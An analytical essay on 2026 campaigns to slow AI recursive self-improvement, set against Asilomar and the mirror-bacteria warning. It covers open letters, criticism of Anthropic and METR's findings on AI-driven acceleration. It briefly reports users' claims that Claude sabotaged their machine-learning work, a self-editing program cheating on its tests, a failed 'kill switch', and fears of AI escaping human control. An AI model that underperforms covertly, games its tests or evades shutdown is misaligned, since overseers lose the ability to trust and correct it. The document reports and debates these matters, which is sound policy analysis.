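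The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 named specific experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. After the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health required laboratories it funded to follow safety guidelines, so a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant as well as the respect of colleagues.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. The group asked funders not to support that goal but saw no need to stop research on mirror-image molecules, which could be useful in medicine. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody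 had a product to give up.

Like researchers who work on mirror life, people working on self-improving AI have raised the alarm before anyone has taken the final step. But they would find it harder to stop just short of that step. A chemist can make mirror-image drugs without making a living mirror cell, whereas a model that writes better software is both a valuable product and a better tool for automating AI research. An earlier campaign, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, had famous supporters, but the institute conceded in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (June 2026) that companies had not heeded it.

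### From the July letter to the November statement

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a way to gain time if AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it, but did not say how this should work. Business Standard notes that they were not asking anyone to pause or to slow today's models. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained that no company was willing to stop alone. Some signatories worried that new rules might favour a few large companies.

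A 28 July copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. About a quarter were anonymous. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but in Granovetter's model they may be less persuasive to a colleague who wants to know whether anyone on her own team will join her.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. In Baum's terms, these signatories were respected messengers addressing their own field, but their request was extrinsic because they wanted the government to help restrain a race in which they were still competing.

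NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation warning, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wrote that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the industry's leading minds. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia rejected the call to slow down.

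Later that month, several heads of state called for international control of frontier AI. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) welcomed their statement in *We must pressure AI companies* but called for further action. He cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had urged countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately until researchers knew how to make it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in ways to verify how countries use AI hardware, which could make an agreement between the United States and China easier to enforce.

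The harshest statement came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that served its interests. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The 80 or more signatories included Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and Miller.

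The signers wanted different things. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed because he feared Anthropic would use regulation to restrain its competitors, according to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants to stop the AI race. The broad coalition attracted attention, but Anthropic could not have satisfied both men by changing one policy. Nathan Lambert, who promotes openly available models, did not sign because he thought the wording was too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that several safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing funding or relationships if they signed. He did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

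The table shows which kinds of work each campaign would affect.

| Campaign, 2026 | Request | Work it targets |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Tools to slow automated AI development if necessary | Mainly a future loop with little or no human control |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | A slower rate of improvement across the industry | All work that makes frontier models more capable |
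| Brakel's statement, 28 September | Immediate limits on RSI | A loop without approval or, on the broad definition, AI-assisted research too |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, 18 November | Rejection of Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | One company's race towards RSI, with no specific limit |

None of these campaigns is mainly about small systems that edit their own code within limits, but a broad restriction on RSI could still affect those systems.

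Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The next day Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. His message, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, celebrated the share sale and did not mention the critics. Anthropic had already defended its February policy change by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards might set the pace. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan denied that the change was a reversal.

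### Checking the campaigners' claims

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) relies heavily on Anthropic's stock market filing and a METR report from 5 November. The institute claims that METR found evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement had nearly doubled the pace of AI development. METR estimated that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the estimate covers one company's models on well-specified tasks, and the whole field may not have sped up as much.

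METR also found that people were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These findings do not show that Anthropic has built a loop without human approval, but they support part of the campaigners' concern, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The rate of progress rose much less, which suggests that they were overestimating or that other parts of the research had not sped up as much.

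METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the report's conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors speed up. His argument is reasonable, though he acknowledged that the redactions also protect information that is commercially valuable to Anthropic.

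The institute also says the filing shows that Claude writes over 90 percent of "its own code". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes the figure as Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September. Those contributions could include many programs that do not change how Claude works, and the figure does not show who decided what to build.

Campaigners could have made a stronger claim about Anthropic's warning threshold. The institute quotes the filing's statement that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*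 (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

Tegmark accused Anthropic of boasting to investors "in private" that RSI was its competitive advantage. But the filing, which describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, is public. The accusation that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety promises is also partly wrong. Anthropic dropped an important promise, but it published the new policy, and Kaplan discussed the change with *Time*. The new policy also added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

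The charge about lobbying is harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans. Anthropic could reply that a company with good safety practices will find sensible rules easier to meet. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, another California AI safety bill.

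### What the companies changed

Campaigners can cite some changes at AI companies as evidence of their influence. After public promises in September, Anthropic gave METR wider access and OpenAI made narrower agreements with outside assessors. METR's study of acceleration is weaker evidence, because McCandlish says Anthropic started that process earlier in the year.

Anthropic also changed a product in a way that might slow other people's AI research. In November, some users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the company had limited some research skills when it trained Claude Fable 5.2, but did not degrade answers about AI research while the model was running. The limits could be a precaution against recursive self-improvement, but they could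 also keep useful skills away from competitors, and they do not show that Anthropic limited the models its own researchers use.

There is little sign that the race has slowed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the months in which Amodei signed the letter and wrote his essay, though it may have started the last run before the essay appeared. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, but the November statement came too late for most investors to reconsider before the sale. The price rose more than 34 percent on the first day of trading, which suggests that the statement did not deter buyers on the open market.

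Security incidents explain some of the changes at least as well as social pressure does. OpenAI paused training in September after its "kill switch" failed, which would have been an obvious reason to stop even if nobody had signed a letter. But incidents cannot explain every change, because Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Its leaders were already worried or saw some advantage in saying they were.

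The companies also face pressure in the opposite direction. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A dated record of a company postponing a training run because staff or the public objected would be much better evidence of their influence than another promise to be careful.

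### Rivals, secrecy and lost benefits

Stigma may shift research to people who care less about public disapproval. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one each have 500 researchers automating AI development. Public criticism persuades 200 to leave the careful company, and 150 of them join the reckless one. The total falls by only 5 percent, from 1,000 to 950, but the reckless company's share rises from 50 to 68 percent. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary on the November statement, makes a similar argument about countries, claiming that stopping the race would cede the future to China.

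This objection is strongest against a campaign aimed at one company. The July signatories tried to avoid the problem by asking for an international effort, and Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, wants the United States and China to jointly supervise the most advanced chips. Such an agreement would need a way to detect violations. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the industry's dependence on huge computing facilities complicates monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. An informal norm would be even harder to enforce, because nobody would have the right to inspect the facilities.

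Criticism can also discourage openness. Much of the evidence against Anthropic came from the company itself, through its disclosures about Claude's share of the work, its stock market filing and the access it gave METR. A competitor that disclosed none of this would have given its critics less evidence. If disclosure brings more condemnation than secrecy, companies will disclose less. Campaigners could reduce this problem by criticising secrecy at least as harshly as the practices that open companies reveal. Governments could also require every frontier developer to publish the same figures.

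Slowing the research could delay large benefits. In his message to investors, Amodei described losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and he hopes AI will speed up medical progress. A slowdown might also delay safety work. According to Fortune (2026), executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will work out how to make future models safe. Pachocki shares this hope but still considers it risky to race towards recursive self-improvement. His position makes sense if people need time to check whether an AI system's safety research is correct.

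A narrower norm would preserve more of these benefits than a stigma on all AI that contributes to AI research. Researchers could disapprove of frontier systems that train their successors without human approval, while accepting AI assistants and small sandboxed experiments. One such experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine, showed how a self-editing program can cheat on its tests, which people would want to know before building anything more powerful. But outsiders could not tell from a finished model whether anyone had properly reviewed the changes that produced it. They would need to see the approval records and talk to the engineers who signed them.
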